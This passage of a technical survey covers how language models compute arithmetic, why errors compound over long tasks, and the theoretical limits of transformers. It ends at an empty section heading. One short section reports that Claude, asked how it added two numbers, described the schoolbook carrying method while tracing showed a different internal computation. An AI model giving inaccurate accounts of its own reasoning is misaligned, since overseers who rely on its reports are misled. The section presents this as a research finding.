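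Networks trained only on multiplication may differ from language models that learned arithmetic from ordinary text. Several groups have looked inside these language models while they complete short sums without written steps. The model is given a prompt such as "36 + 59 =" and must produce the answer in a single pass through its layers.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two Llama 3 models perform the four basic arithmetic operations. They swapped activations between prompts to find the parts of the network that affect the answer. A neuron in these models is a single unit whose activation depends on the input and makes certain answers more or less likely. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic.

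Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. For 226 − 68, many such rules apply, and each one slightly raises the score of 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They assigned 91% of the important neurons to a type of rule, although they had defined the types themselves.

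To check that the rules matter, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems to which those neurons' rule applied, and by less on other problems. The other rules still pushed the model towards the right answer, so accuracy didn't collapse. On problems the intact model got wrong, plenty of rules applied, but together they pushed it less strongly towards the correct answer than on problems it got right.

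Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly process. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. In all three models, the activations for a number a are close to a combination of a itself and its positions on several circles:

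`a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)   for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100`

On the circle with period 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 26 share a position, because they have the same last digit. A circle combined with a straight line gives a helix. On each circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, like turning the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59, the circles give these results:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
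| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, compared with 36 degrees on the circle with period 10. The circles with shorter periods therefore help to separate 95 from 94 and 96, although the circle with period 100 would be enough if the network could read it exactly.

In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices for the two addends to the last position, the middle layers build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced activations with their fitted helix, the model kept most of its ability to add, which is evidence that it uses the helix in the calculation. They did not find out how the model combines two helices into one, but they suspect it uses trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The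 helix explained integer division and multiplication by 1.5 less well than addition.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connect the two accounts. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, that account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, and each group computes the sum on one circle. Two of the neurons handle odd and even numbers, and switching them off shifted probability towards neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. A neuron that responds to even sums fits the description of a heuristic when studied alone, but it also helps compute the sum on the circle with period 2.

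The model uses the same neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the intermediate result into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered 14. In 63% of the cases where the model had named the wrong month, the transferred result was still the correct sum, so the error was often in the conversion rather than the addition. Goodfire, the company behind the study, notes a weakness in another of its tests in a plain-language account, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. To change the model's answer by moving it along the circles, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size.

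This line of work also includes a repair similar to Bai and colleagues'. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to place the numbers in month questions more exactly on their circles, without training it on the answers. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, about as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the gain was on sums within the training range or slightly above it. Copying the improved circles into the original model had almost no effect, so the training must have changed something else too.

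### What Claude does and how it explains it

In 2025, researchers traced how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits and a stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the paths give 95. The tracing method captures only part of the computation, but the two paths resemble the circles, which also combine a rough size with exact remainders.

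The researchers found the stored fact even when the model processed texts that contain no visible sum. In one text, the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the part of the network for "6 plus 9" with the part for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses a general fact about last digits, since recalling a memorized citation would not depend on that fact.

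When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the tracing showed the same two paths behind its answer as before. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, while its way of adding came from training on many kinds of text. The finding covers only an explanation given after the answer, not steps written before it.

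### Parity in wrong answers

Errors can offer hints about internals that researchers have not examined. Bolton and colleagues' Qwen3.5-2B, which kept the right parity in 92.7% of its wrong tens digits, is such a case. The sample is large, with 3,542 wrong digits, and the effect differs greatly between models:

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
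| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

The results for Llama and Gemma are at chance level. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these two models may be too inaccurate to show a pattern, since a model that guesses cannot show one. Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-2B got most products of two three-digit numbers wrong, yet 91% of its wrong hundreds digits had the right parity. Differences in tokenization don't explain the results either, because Gemma reads numbers digit by digit, as Qwen does, and Llama showed no effect even when spaces between the digits made it do the same.

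The circles found in addition suggest a possible cause. A product's remainder after division by 20 determines its last digit and whether its tens digit is odd or even. A network that computes this remainder correctly but has a slightly wrong estimate of the product's size could miss by 20 or 40 but rarely by 10. Sato's example fits this, since another Qwen model answered 1,006 instead of 986 for 34 × 29. Feucht and colleagues found a circle with period 20, but in Llama and for sums. Bolton and colleagues examined only outputs, so the explanation remains a guess for Qwen. The effect is absent in Llama-3.2-3B, which suggests that periodic features in a model's addition do not necessarily affect its multiplication errors.

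### Between stored patterns and an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues place their models "somewhere in the middle" between memorization and a robust algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an algorithm. They disagree partly because they describe the models at different levels, as the grouped neurons in Llama show. Finding a number from its approximate size and its remainders is a valid method, and it works for sums that never occurred in training. But it depends on many stored facts and imprecise estimates, so it can get an easy sum wrong, unlike correctly executed column addition.

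These findings fit the pattern-matching hypothesis of 2023 only loosely. A fact such as "6 plus 9 ends in 5" is a small piece of a computation, and Claude uses it in sums, tables and citations. If recalling facts of this size counts as pattern matching, then so does a pupil's use of memorized one-digit sums. But these accounts describe no procedure that would work for numbers of any length. The sums were so short that most of the models read each number as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with one token per digit might work differently, and Kantamneni and Tegmark expect such models to need extra steps to combine the digits.

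The successful multiplication network comes closer to the schoolbook method, because it collects the right products for each column and accounts for the carry. But its heads attend to fixed positions in a question of fixed length. It has a separate route for each of the eight digits instead of one repeated rule, so there is little reason to expect it to multiply five-digit numbers. A network may therefore compute correct intermediate values and still fail to generalize to longer problems.

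Small networks are better evidence of larger transformers' abilities than of their limits. Two layers are enough for four-digit multiplication, so larger transformers have enough layers too. The stall under ordinary training is weaker evidence about large models, because pre-training has already given them useful features for numbers. The periodic features appear in both the two-layer network and models with billions of parameters. But Feucht and colleagues caution against assuming that their mechanism exists outside Llama 3.1 8B, and no one has published a comparable analysis of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 models that Dziri and colleagues tested.

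## The argument that errors compound with the number of steps

Even a network that has learned the right method can make errors when applying it. Dziri and colleagues hypothesized in their 2023 study that these errors make failure almost certain once a task is long enough. They supported this error-propagation hypothesis with two mathematical propositions, one for parallel steps and one for steps that each start from the previous step's result.

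### Steps that run side by side

In the first proposition, a task applies an operation g to n separate inputs and then combines the n results. For 4,217 × 3,586, g multiplies 4,217 by one digit of the second number, n is 4, and the combining step shifts and adds the four partial products. Suppose a model gets each application of g wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. Independent probabilities multiply, so

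`P(all n steps correct) = (1 − ε)^n`

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of 100 correct steps in a row is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The chance of 1,000 correct steps in a row is about 0.00004.

Two wrong partial products can still add up to the right answer if their errors cancel out. Let cₙ be an upper bound on the chance of such a coincidence, and assume that the model never makes a mistake in the combining step. A right answer then requires either n correct steps or a coincidence:

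`P(correct answer) ≤ (1 − ε)^n + cₙ (1 − (1 − ε)^n)`

As n grows, (1 − ε)^n approaches zero, leaving only cₙ, the chance of reaching the right answer by coincidence. In multiplication, cₙ falls exponentially as the numbers get longer, so the total chance of a right answer also approaches zero.

Dziri and colleagues' formulas and proofs for both propositions show that the probability of a right answer decreases exponentially with n, but their informal statements mistakenly say this of the probability of a wrong answer.

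The assumption that errors are independent is stronger than it looks. A model could multiply perfectly except that it always gets 4,217 × 8 wrong. If errors were independent, the paper's corollary for multiplication would imply from this one mistake that the model will almost certainly fail on long products. But the model would solve every product whose first factor is not 4,217, however long the second factor is, because its errors all fall on a few problems instead of spreading evenly over all of them.

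### Steps that run one after another

The second proposition covers a task that applies g repeatedly, each time to the previous output, as when a carry passes from column to column. Let sₙ be the chance that the result is right after n steps. There are two ways to be right at step n. Either the previous result was right and the model makes no mistake now, or the previous result was wrong and the model reaches the right value anyway. If the chance of such a recovery is at most c, then

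`sₙ ≤ (1 − ε) sₙ₋₁ + c (1 − sₙ₋₁) = (1 − ε − c) sₙ₋₁ + c`

Starting from s₁ = 1 − ε and applying this inequality again and again gives

`sₙ ≤ c/(c + ε) + (1 − ε − c)^(n−1) × (1 − ε − c/(c + ε))`

The second term shrinks to zero as n grows, provided that c + ε is less than 1, and the ceiling settles at c/(c + ε). At that level, as many runs recover at each step as go wrong. The table shows the ceiling for an error rate of 2% and four recovery chances:

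| Recovery chance c | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 36% | 13% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 82% | 38% | 16% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 83% | 56% | 51% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

The error rate is the same in every row, so only the recovery chance determines whether a model can realistically complete long tasks. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than ε. They treat recovery as luck, since a wrong input will rarely lead to the right output if g has many possible outputs and errors spread evenly over them. This leaves out a model that notices a mistake and redoes the step.

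The assumption also fits some of the study's tasks poorly. The dynamic programming recursion takes a maximum at every step, and a maximum can be correct even when one of its inputs is wrong. In the worked example [3, 2, 1, 5, 2], suppose a model writes dp₅ = 1 instead of 2. It then computes dp₃ as max(5, 1 + 1, 0), which is still 5, and ends with the correct selection. In the formal version, the run still counts as wrong because the false value remains in the record, but the final answer would be scored as correct. The study's restoration errors, in which a wrong step produced a correct value, are recoveries of this kind, and they were common in the puzzles and the dynamic programming task.

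Dziri and colleagues note that the propositions apply to any high-performing solver of such tasks. Neither proof uses attention or next-token prediction. The same formula applies to a pupil who makes one mistake in a hundred steps and to a pocket calculator, which makes far fewer. The propositions therefore can't establish a limit specific to transformers without the further premise that transformers make too many errors and correct too few. The acceptable error rate depends on the length of the task. If errors are never corrected, a 90% chance of completing 100 steps correctly requires an error rate of about 0.1% per step, and the same chance over 10,000 steps requires about 0.001%.

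### LeCun's version of the argument

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument about all autoregressive language models. In *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) writes that such models "are doomed". He argues that if each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He calls the problem unfixable without a major redesign and refers readers to the 2023 study. He had already used the argument in a debate in March 2023, and he repeated the claim at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

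Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but notes that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors, and a model that never recovers from an error. LeCun's formula is the second proposition with a recovery chance of zero. Miranda suggests comparing it with a model that can recover, especially when a program checks its output. The appendix of the 2023 paper contains a version of this, with valid and invalid states and a chance of moving between them. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

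The argument is harder to reconcile with what models do when it counts tokens instead of reasoning steps. At an error rate of 1% per token, half of all texts would be wrong after about 70 tokens. The early version of o1 that wrote about 5,300 hidden tokens per logic puzzle would have needed an error rate of at most about 0.013% to get half of such texts right. It is more plausible that most tokens can't make an answer wrong, or that the model can correct the error when one does.

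*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) develops the first of these explanations. It cites measurements in which only about 5% to 10% of tokens depended on distant parts of the text, while the rest became more predictable as the text grew. The exponent should then count only these critical tokens, and if their number stops growing, accuracy should stop falling. This explanation suits an essay better than long multiplication, where extra digits add critical steps.

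A contributor to the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that readers want a text to make sense, not to match one particular sequence. LeCun partly allows for this, since he refers to a set of correct answers. But that set can also include texts that make a mistake and then correct it, so a wrong token does not necessarily make the answer wrong.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) treats LeCun's argument and the 2023 propositions as two accounts of one "snowballing" failure. The paper points out that this failure concerns only how a model carries out a plan when it generates text, and that a program running the model could detect an error, go back and try something else. Whether training can teach the model a good plan is a separate question.

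### Whether the error rate stays constant

If a model made errors at a constant rate per step, its accuracy at one problem size would predict its accuracy at another. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes 9 one-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16. The number of additions and carries grows at a similar rate. In the test by Balter and colleagues, GPT-4o's estimated accuracy was 91% on three-digit numbers. A constant error rate predicts about 0.91^(16/9), or 85%, on four-digit numbers, but the estimate was 18%. GPT-5.4's estimated accuracy was 99% on three-digit numbers, which predicts 97% on five-digit numbers, but the estimate was below 1%. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 solved 92% of three-digit products with scratchpads in its prompt. That predicts 79% on five-digit products, but its accuracy fell to zero on the hardest products.

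A fixed error rate per step can't explain declines this steep. Either individual steps became harder as the numbers grew, as the one-line addition in the scratchpads did, or the models were not working through the steps at all.

Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun and colleagues studied execution more directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They first turn the compounding argument around. Under LeCun's assumptions, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes a task of length H with probability s, where

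`H = ln(s) / ln(p)`

For a success rate of 50%, this gives the following lengths:

| Accuracy per step | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | about 693 steps |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lets a model complete tasks ten times as long, even though the gain looks negligible in a test of single steps. The formula used to predict failure on long tasks therefore also implies that small improvements in per-step accuracy bring rapid progress.

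In the experiments, a model received a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of many five-letter words. On each turn it received one of the words and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "chair" stood for 41 and "grape" for −7, the total after those two words would be 34.

Qwen3-32B was the best of the models that answered without reasoning. Its first step was nearly perfect, but its chance of a faultless run fell below half in fewer than 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, this would have taken about 69 turns. The accuracy of individual turns fell as the conversation grew, even when Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones, so part of the decline came from the length of the text alone. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this effect of length, at least for 100 turns.

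The researchers gave models many words at once and looked for the most words they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Models could add up far more when they wrote out their reasoning. The last column shows the constant error rate that would produce each result if errors were independent.

| Model | Words added | Implied error rate per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 0.05% |
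| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

Large models that had to answer without reasoning, such as DeepSeek V3, could not add the numbers for more than six words. All these results date from 2025. The researchers concede that a model can add the numbers in any order and in groups, so the test doesn't require 2,176 steps that each depend on the one before. But the results show that error rates differ greatly between models and can become very low.

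Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose another pattern for how errors build up. In their account, attention picks up a little noise from irrelevant tokens, the noise accumulates over the length of the text, and the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which an error can go. With two directions, the accuracy on a problem of length L is

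`accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r L²))`

The table compares this with independent errors, with both curves set to 63% at length 100:

| Length | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 89% | 80% | 63% | 40% | 16% |
| Accumulating noise | 100% | 98% | 63% | 22% | 6% |

When noise accumulates, accuracy stays nearly perfect for a long stretch and then falls suddenly, much like the collapse Shojaee and colleagues saw in their puzzles. Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. The tasks included multiplication by 7,869, the dynamic programming problem from the 2023 study and the Tower of Hanoi. For the last two, the prompt included the method. Their formula fitted most of the results well, while the formula for independent errors did not.

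The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model switched methods as the numbers grew. It fitted again when the prompt prescribed one method. In another test, the researchers asked Flash to treat numbers as polynomials, which marks each digit's place with a label such as x³. Flash then multiplied more accurately than Pro did with an ordinary prompt, which supports the idea that errors arise when attention strays from the relevant digits.

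The evidence for the mechanism is indirect, however, because the researchers did not examine the networks' internals. A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many kinds of decline, and a different assumption about how fast the noise grows fitted about as well. Dziri and colleagues state in their 2023 paper that transformers can in principle express all three of its tasks, but Raju and Netrapalli attribute to them the view that transformers can't express compositional functions, and present their own account as an alternative to it. The two groups agree that errors accumulate and disagree mainly about how.

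Errors are also spread unevenly over the steps. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, tested four open models of moderate size on seven tasks of adjustable length, including multiplication. They sorted the mistakes in each chain of thought into about five to ten types per task. One or two types accounted for most of the errors and became more frequent as the tasks grew, while the others changed little. In a word puzzle with 50 actions, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling a wrong name.

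Li and colleagues traced many of these mistakes to particular attention heads that strengthened the wrong token and suppressed the right one. Switching off a single head often restored the right token. An automatic version of this repair raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 6.8 points. When the researchers told the system exactly where the errors were, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 61.3%. This gain shows how much of the error rate comes from a few faults inside the network, but achieving it in practice would require a reliable way to find the errors.

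### What happens after the first error

Under the second proposition, every wrong result has the same small chance of recovery. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that errors can also make further errors more likely. They inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns at a chosen rate and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the record contained more errors, and larger models were no less vulnerable. They suggest that a model trained to continue a text plausibly will continue an error-filled text with more errors.

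This effect can't reduce the share of faultless runs, because the effect begins only after a run contains an error. It matters in tasks that allow repairs, because it lowers the chance of recovery. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for a correct result instead of a plausible continuation, or that the models may have ignored their earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns helped models that did not reason, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

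Steps also depend on one another in multiplication, where models predicted the last digits of products better after correct digits than after wrong ones. Gambardella and colleagues conclude that compounding alone does not explain this, and that the models must somehow represent internally whether the text so far is right.

Agents, which are models that use tools over many turns, succeed more often than the independent formula predicts in some tests and less often in others. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked requests to web services. Multiplying the success rates of the individual subtasks predicts that about 41% of the longest chains would succeed, but 74% did. Shortcuts and recovery from errors may each explain part of the difference. Successful runs on 20 subtasks typically needed only 14 calls, because the final result did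 not depend on every earlier subtask.

In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, which implies 33.0% for tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22.2% of those. The paper attributes the shortfall to correlated errors, because an agent that makes a wrong assumption tends to stick to it. But correlation by itself would raise the completion rate for long tasks, because errors concentrated in the same runs leave more runs free of them. The shortfall suggests that later steps were harder or that the model recovered less often in long tasks. The average completion rate over ten models was 50.5% for long tasks and 52.1% for very long ones, so it did not keep falling with length.

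The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding a "useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) replaces the constant error rate with one that can change at every step and depend on what has happened so far. It also classifies a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. In that model, the chance that a long run avoids irreversible failure depends mainly on how often the agent detects an error and recovers in time.

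Showing a model examples of recovery from errors does not necessarily teach it to recover. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained three small models on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the worked examples, they inserted a wrong step and then the words "Ah! I made a mistake" before each of one to four correct steps. The models learned to write those words and the correct step that followed, but not the wrong step.

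Compared with training on correct examples only, accuracy on multiplication rose by less than five points. On Sudoku it rose by about ten points for two models and not at all for the third. The models had learned to recognize artificial errors but often missed natural ones, which the researchers took from twin models trained only on correct examples. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of the artificial errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication it recognized 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%, and it repeated the original mistake in a quarter of the cases it failed to correct.

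The artificial errors were realistic in that, for each model, they included at least 95% of the natural errors in a sample. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model has to practise on its own mistakes, in the situations where it makes them, and that this may be why reinforcement learning works better. They did not train a model that way for comparison.

Qwen2.5's small gain in multiplication is also consistent with a substantial ability to correct errors, because the model already solved 92% of the problems. Correcting 40% of the remaining failures would raise its accuracy only to about 95%. By the second proposition's formula, a 40% chance of recovery at each step would be more than enough to keep long calculations on course, if the model maintained that rate at greater lengths.

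### Splitting the task and voting on each step

Error correction can also come from outside the model, for example from a vote among several replies on each move. In the million-move Tower of Hanoi run by Meyerson and colleagues, the error rate on typical short replies was roughly one in a thousand. At that rate, if votes are independent and a move must lead by three votes to be accepted, the whole run would fail about once in a thousand attempts.

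At this error rate, raising the required lead by one vote allows about a thousand times as many steps, so the number of votes per step grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. This slow growth depends on splitting the task into single moves. If one request covered many moves, all of them would have to be right for the vote to count as correct, and the computation needed would rise exponentially with the number of moves per request.

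Pushkin and Abbé found a second benefit of splitting. Presenting each step in isolation did more to make long runs reliable than merely shortening the text that a model sees. This fits the finding that a model's earlier errors can mislead it, since an isolated step contains no record of them.

Voting also depends on errors being independent across several answers to the same question. In a trial with 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both of two separate runs. In the full run, however, when Meyerson and colleagues included overlong or badly formatted replies, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independence would predict. One move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding the overlong and badly formatted replies reduced these shared errors, but it may not remove consistent errors like those in Checker Jumping.

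The 2023 study's claim is about unaided transformers, so it does not cover code execution, splitting or voting. The propositions hold for any solver that meets their conditions. To determine whether a particular model does, researchers have to measure how its error rate changes with length and how often it corrects its own mistakes, and repeat this for each new model and task.

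## What transformers can compute in principle, with and without written steps

The compounding argument assumes that a model has a method and sometimes makes mistakes in carrying it out. A model can also fail because no setting of its parameters computes the right function, or because such a setting exists but training does not find it. Theorists call the first problem one of expressive power and the second one of learnability, and treat both separately from reliable execution. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) points out that standard training is not guaranteed to find a solution even when one exists. A proof that no solution exists holds for any data and any training method.

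Dziri and colleagues accepted that transformers can express all three of their tasks, and studied whether models execute them correctly. Later theoretical papers nevertheless cite the 2023 failures as examples of limits on expressive power, so it matters which theorems cover those tasks.

### One pass through the layers

A transformer predicts each token by passing the text through its layers once. At each layer, a position's activations can depend only on the previous layer's activations at that position and earlier ones. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that information can therefore travel at most L steps in a network with L layers. A longer text adds positions, which the network processes in parallel, but it doesn't add sequential steps.

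Long multiplication takes more sequential steps as the numbers get longer, because a carry can pass from column to column. A network with a fixed number of layers cannot follow that procedure in a single pass once the numbers are long enough. It could still get the right answer by a different method that needs fewer sequential steps.

Complexity theorists study this kind of computation with circuits, which are diagrams of simple gates that work on zeros and ones. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY (whether more than half of the inputs are 1), and each can have any number of inputs. Roughly speaking, TC0 contains the problems that can be solved in a fixed number of rounds, with many simple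 steps done at once in each round.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, summarize earlier proofs that a transformer that answers without written steps can solve only problems in the circuit class TC0. The proofs cover transformers with limited numerical precision, in which the number of bits per value is proportional to the logarithm of the text's length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, say circuits are well suited to studying what transformers can compute because features such as attention and precision correspond to particular types and sizes of circuit.

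Tracking five cups through a long list of rearrangements is a problem that probably lies outside TC0. Most theorists believe that no fixed number of parallel rounds is enough to work out where each cup ends up for lists of every length, but nobody has proved it. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that the same conjecture limits how transformers can solve two school tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. If the conjecture is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve these at every size without written steps only if its width grows faster than any power of the input length.

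### Multiplication lies within the bound

Multiplying two whole numbers, by contrast, is in TC0. A circuit can compute all the one-digit products at once, since each depends on only two digits, and then add them with MAJORITY gates in a fixed number of rounds. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* that a fixed number of transformer layers, with a width that grows as n², is enough to multiply two n-digit numbers without written steps.

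Their construction needs logarithmic precision, the same precision the TC0 bound assumes, and they consider this a fair model of ordinary 32-bit numbers. If the precision stays constant as the input grows, the network's size must grow faster than any power of the input length. In their experiments, lower precision reduced accuracy only slightly on the addition of two numbers but significantly on multiplication.

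Multiplication is in TC0, so the TC0 bound does not explain why GPT-3 and GPT-4 failed on products of four- and five-digit numbers. Even if multiplication were outside TC0, the bound would explain little, because it concerns inputs that grow without limit, and a large enough network can compute any function on inputs of a fixed size. GPT-2 Small learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without written steps, which shows that a modest transformer has enough capacity for the task.

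### Finding a grandparent

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved a limit on function composition without relying on any unproved conjecture. Function composition means applying one function to the result of another, as in finding a grandparent. Suppose a prompt lists everyone's mother ("The mother of John is Helen") and everyone's father ("The father of Helen is Paul"), and then asks for the father of John's mother. If g gives a person's mother and f a person's father, the answer is f(g(John)).

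The proof uses three imaginary people. Faye knows all of f, Grace knows all of g, and Xavier has to answer the question. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can just send "Helen". Faye does not know that Xavier will need Helen's father, so her message has to let him find anyone's father. With n people there are nⁿ possible functions f, so telling them apart takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer bits, at least two functions lead to the same message. Xavier cannot tell which one is right, and he will sometimes be asked about a person for whom they differ.

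A single attention layer is in Xavier's position. Each of its H heads computes a weighted average over the text, and the sentences about f contribute only d numbers and one total weight to that average. At p bits per number, the layer receives H(d + 1)p bits about f. It cannot answer every question correctly if

`H(d + 1)p < n log n`

Let R be the difference between the two sides. For random functions and questions, the chance of a wrong answer is at least R / (3n log n). This lower bound is always below one third.

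The largest GPT-3 model has 96 heads per layer, and each head outputs 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the left side is about 198,000 bits, so the theorem applies to one such layer only if the genealogy has more than about 14,000 people. With 20,000 people, it guarantees an error rate of about 10%. Real layers may fail with far fewer people, because the proof lets the three people encode their messages in any way, while attention can only form weighted averages.

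Peng and colleagues also observe that g hardly matters to the proof, because the proof gives Xavier the name "Helen". The layer cannot look up a value of f when the position that needs the answer does not yet hold the name to look up. More layers can solve this, because one layer can fetch Helen and a later one her father. The theorem covers only a single layer, although Peng and colleagues suspected that larger networks have a similar weakness.

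### More layers, longer chains

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extended the result to any fixed number of layers, again without relying on an unproved conjecture. The task is a chain of L lookups, in which each result determines where to look in the next table. The prompt lists the tables in the reverse of the order in which the solver needs them. Autoregressive transformers use causal masking, which prevents each position from using later text. The positions that hold the final lookup's table, which appears first in the prompt, therefore have no information about which entry the earlier lookups will select.

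For a prompt of n tokens, a network with L layers cannot perform L lookups if

`Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))`

One extra layer makes the task easy for a small network. The proof depends on causal masking, and a transformer that reads the text in both directions needs only about log L layers.

The exponent in this condition is 1/16 for one layer and 1/256 for two. Even if Hdp were only 2, a two-layer network would meet the condition only for prompts of at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens, or about 10⁷⁷. The true threshold may be far lower, but the theorem does not imply that any existing model will fail. Its value is theoretical. It is the first unconditional proof that each additional layer can greatly expand what a transformer with causal masking can compute.

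Chen and colleagues present their theorem as a theoretical justification for the difficulties found in 2023. Peng and colleagues make a similar claim for another result of theirs, which covers any fixed number of layers. They show that a computer can simulate one pass of a transformer using memory proportional to the logarithm of the prompt's length. If standard conjectures hold, this is too little to evaluate an arbitrary circuit described in the prompt. Since multiplication and the dynamic programming task can be written as circuits, Peng and colleagues believe the result does much to explain the failures.

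This inference is weak for multiplication. In the general problem, the circuit changes from prompt to prompt, but long multiplication uses the same circuit for all numbers of a given length, and a shallow circuit can compute the same answers. A special case like this can be easy even when the general problem is hard. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026), which proves similar bounds for another type of network, notes that a limit on function composition carries over to another task only if composition problems can be translated into that task without greatly increasing their length or the memory they need. Peng and colleagues point to an affinity between the problems but do not give such a translation. They also warn that "composition" in their theorem is a precise mathematical concept, while the "compositionality" of the 2023 study is much broader and informal.

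### What written steps add

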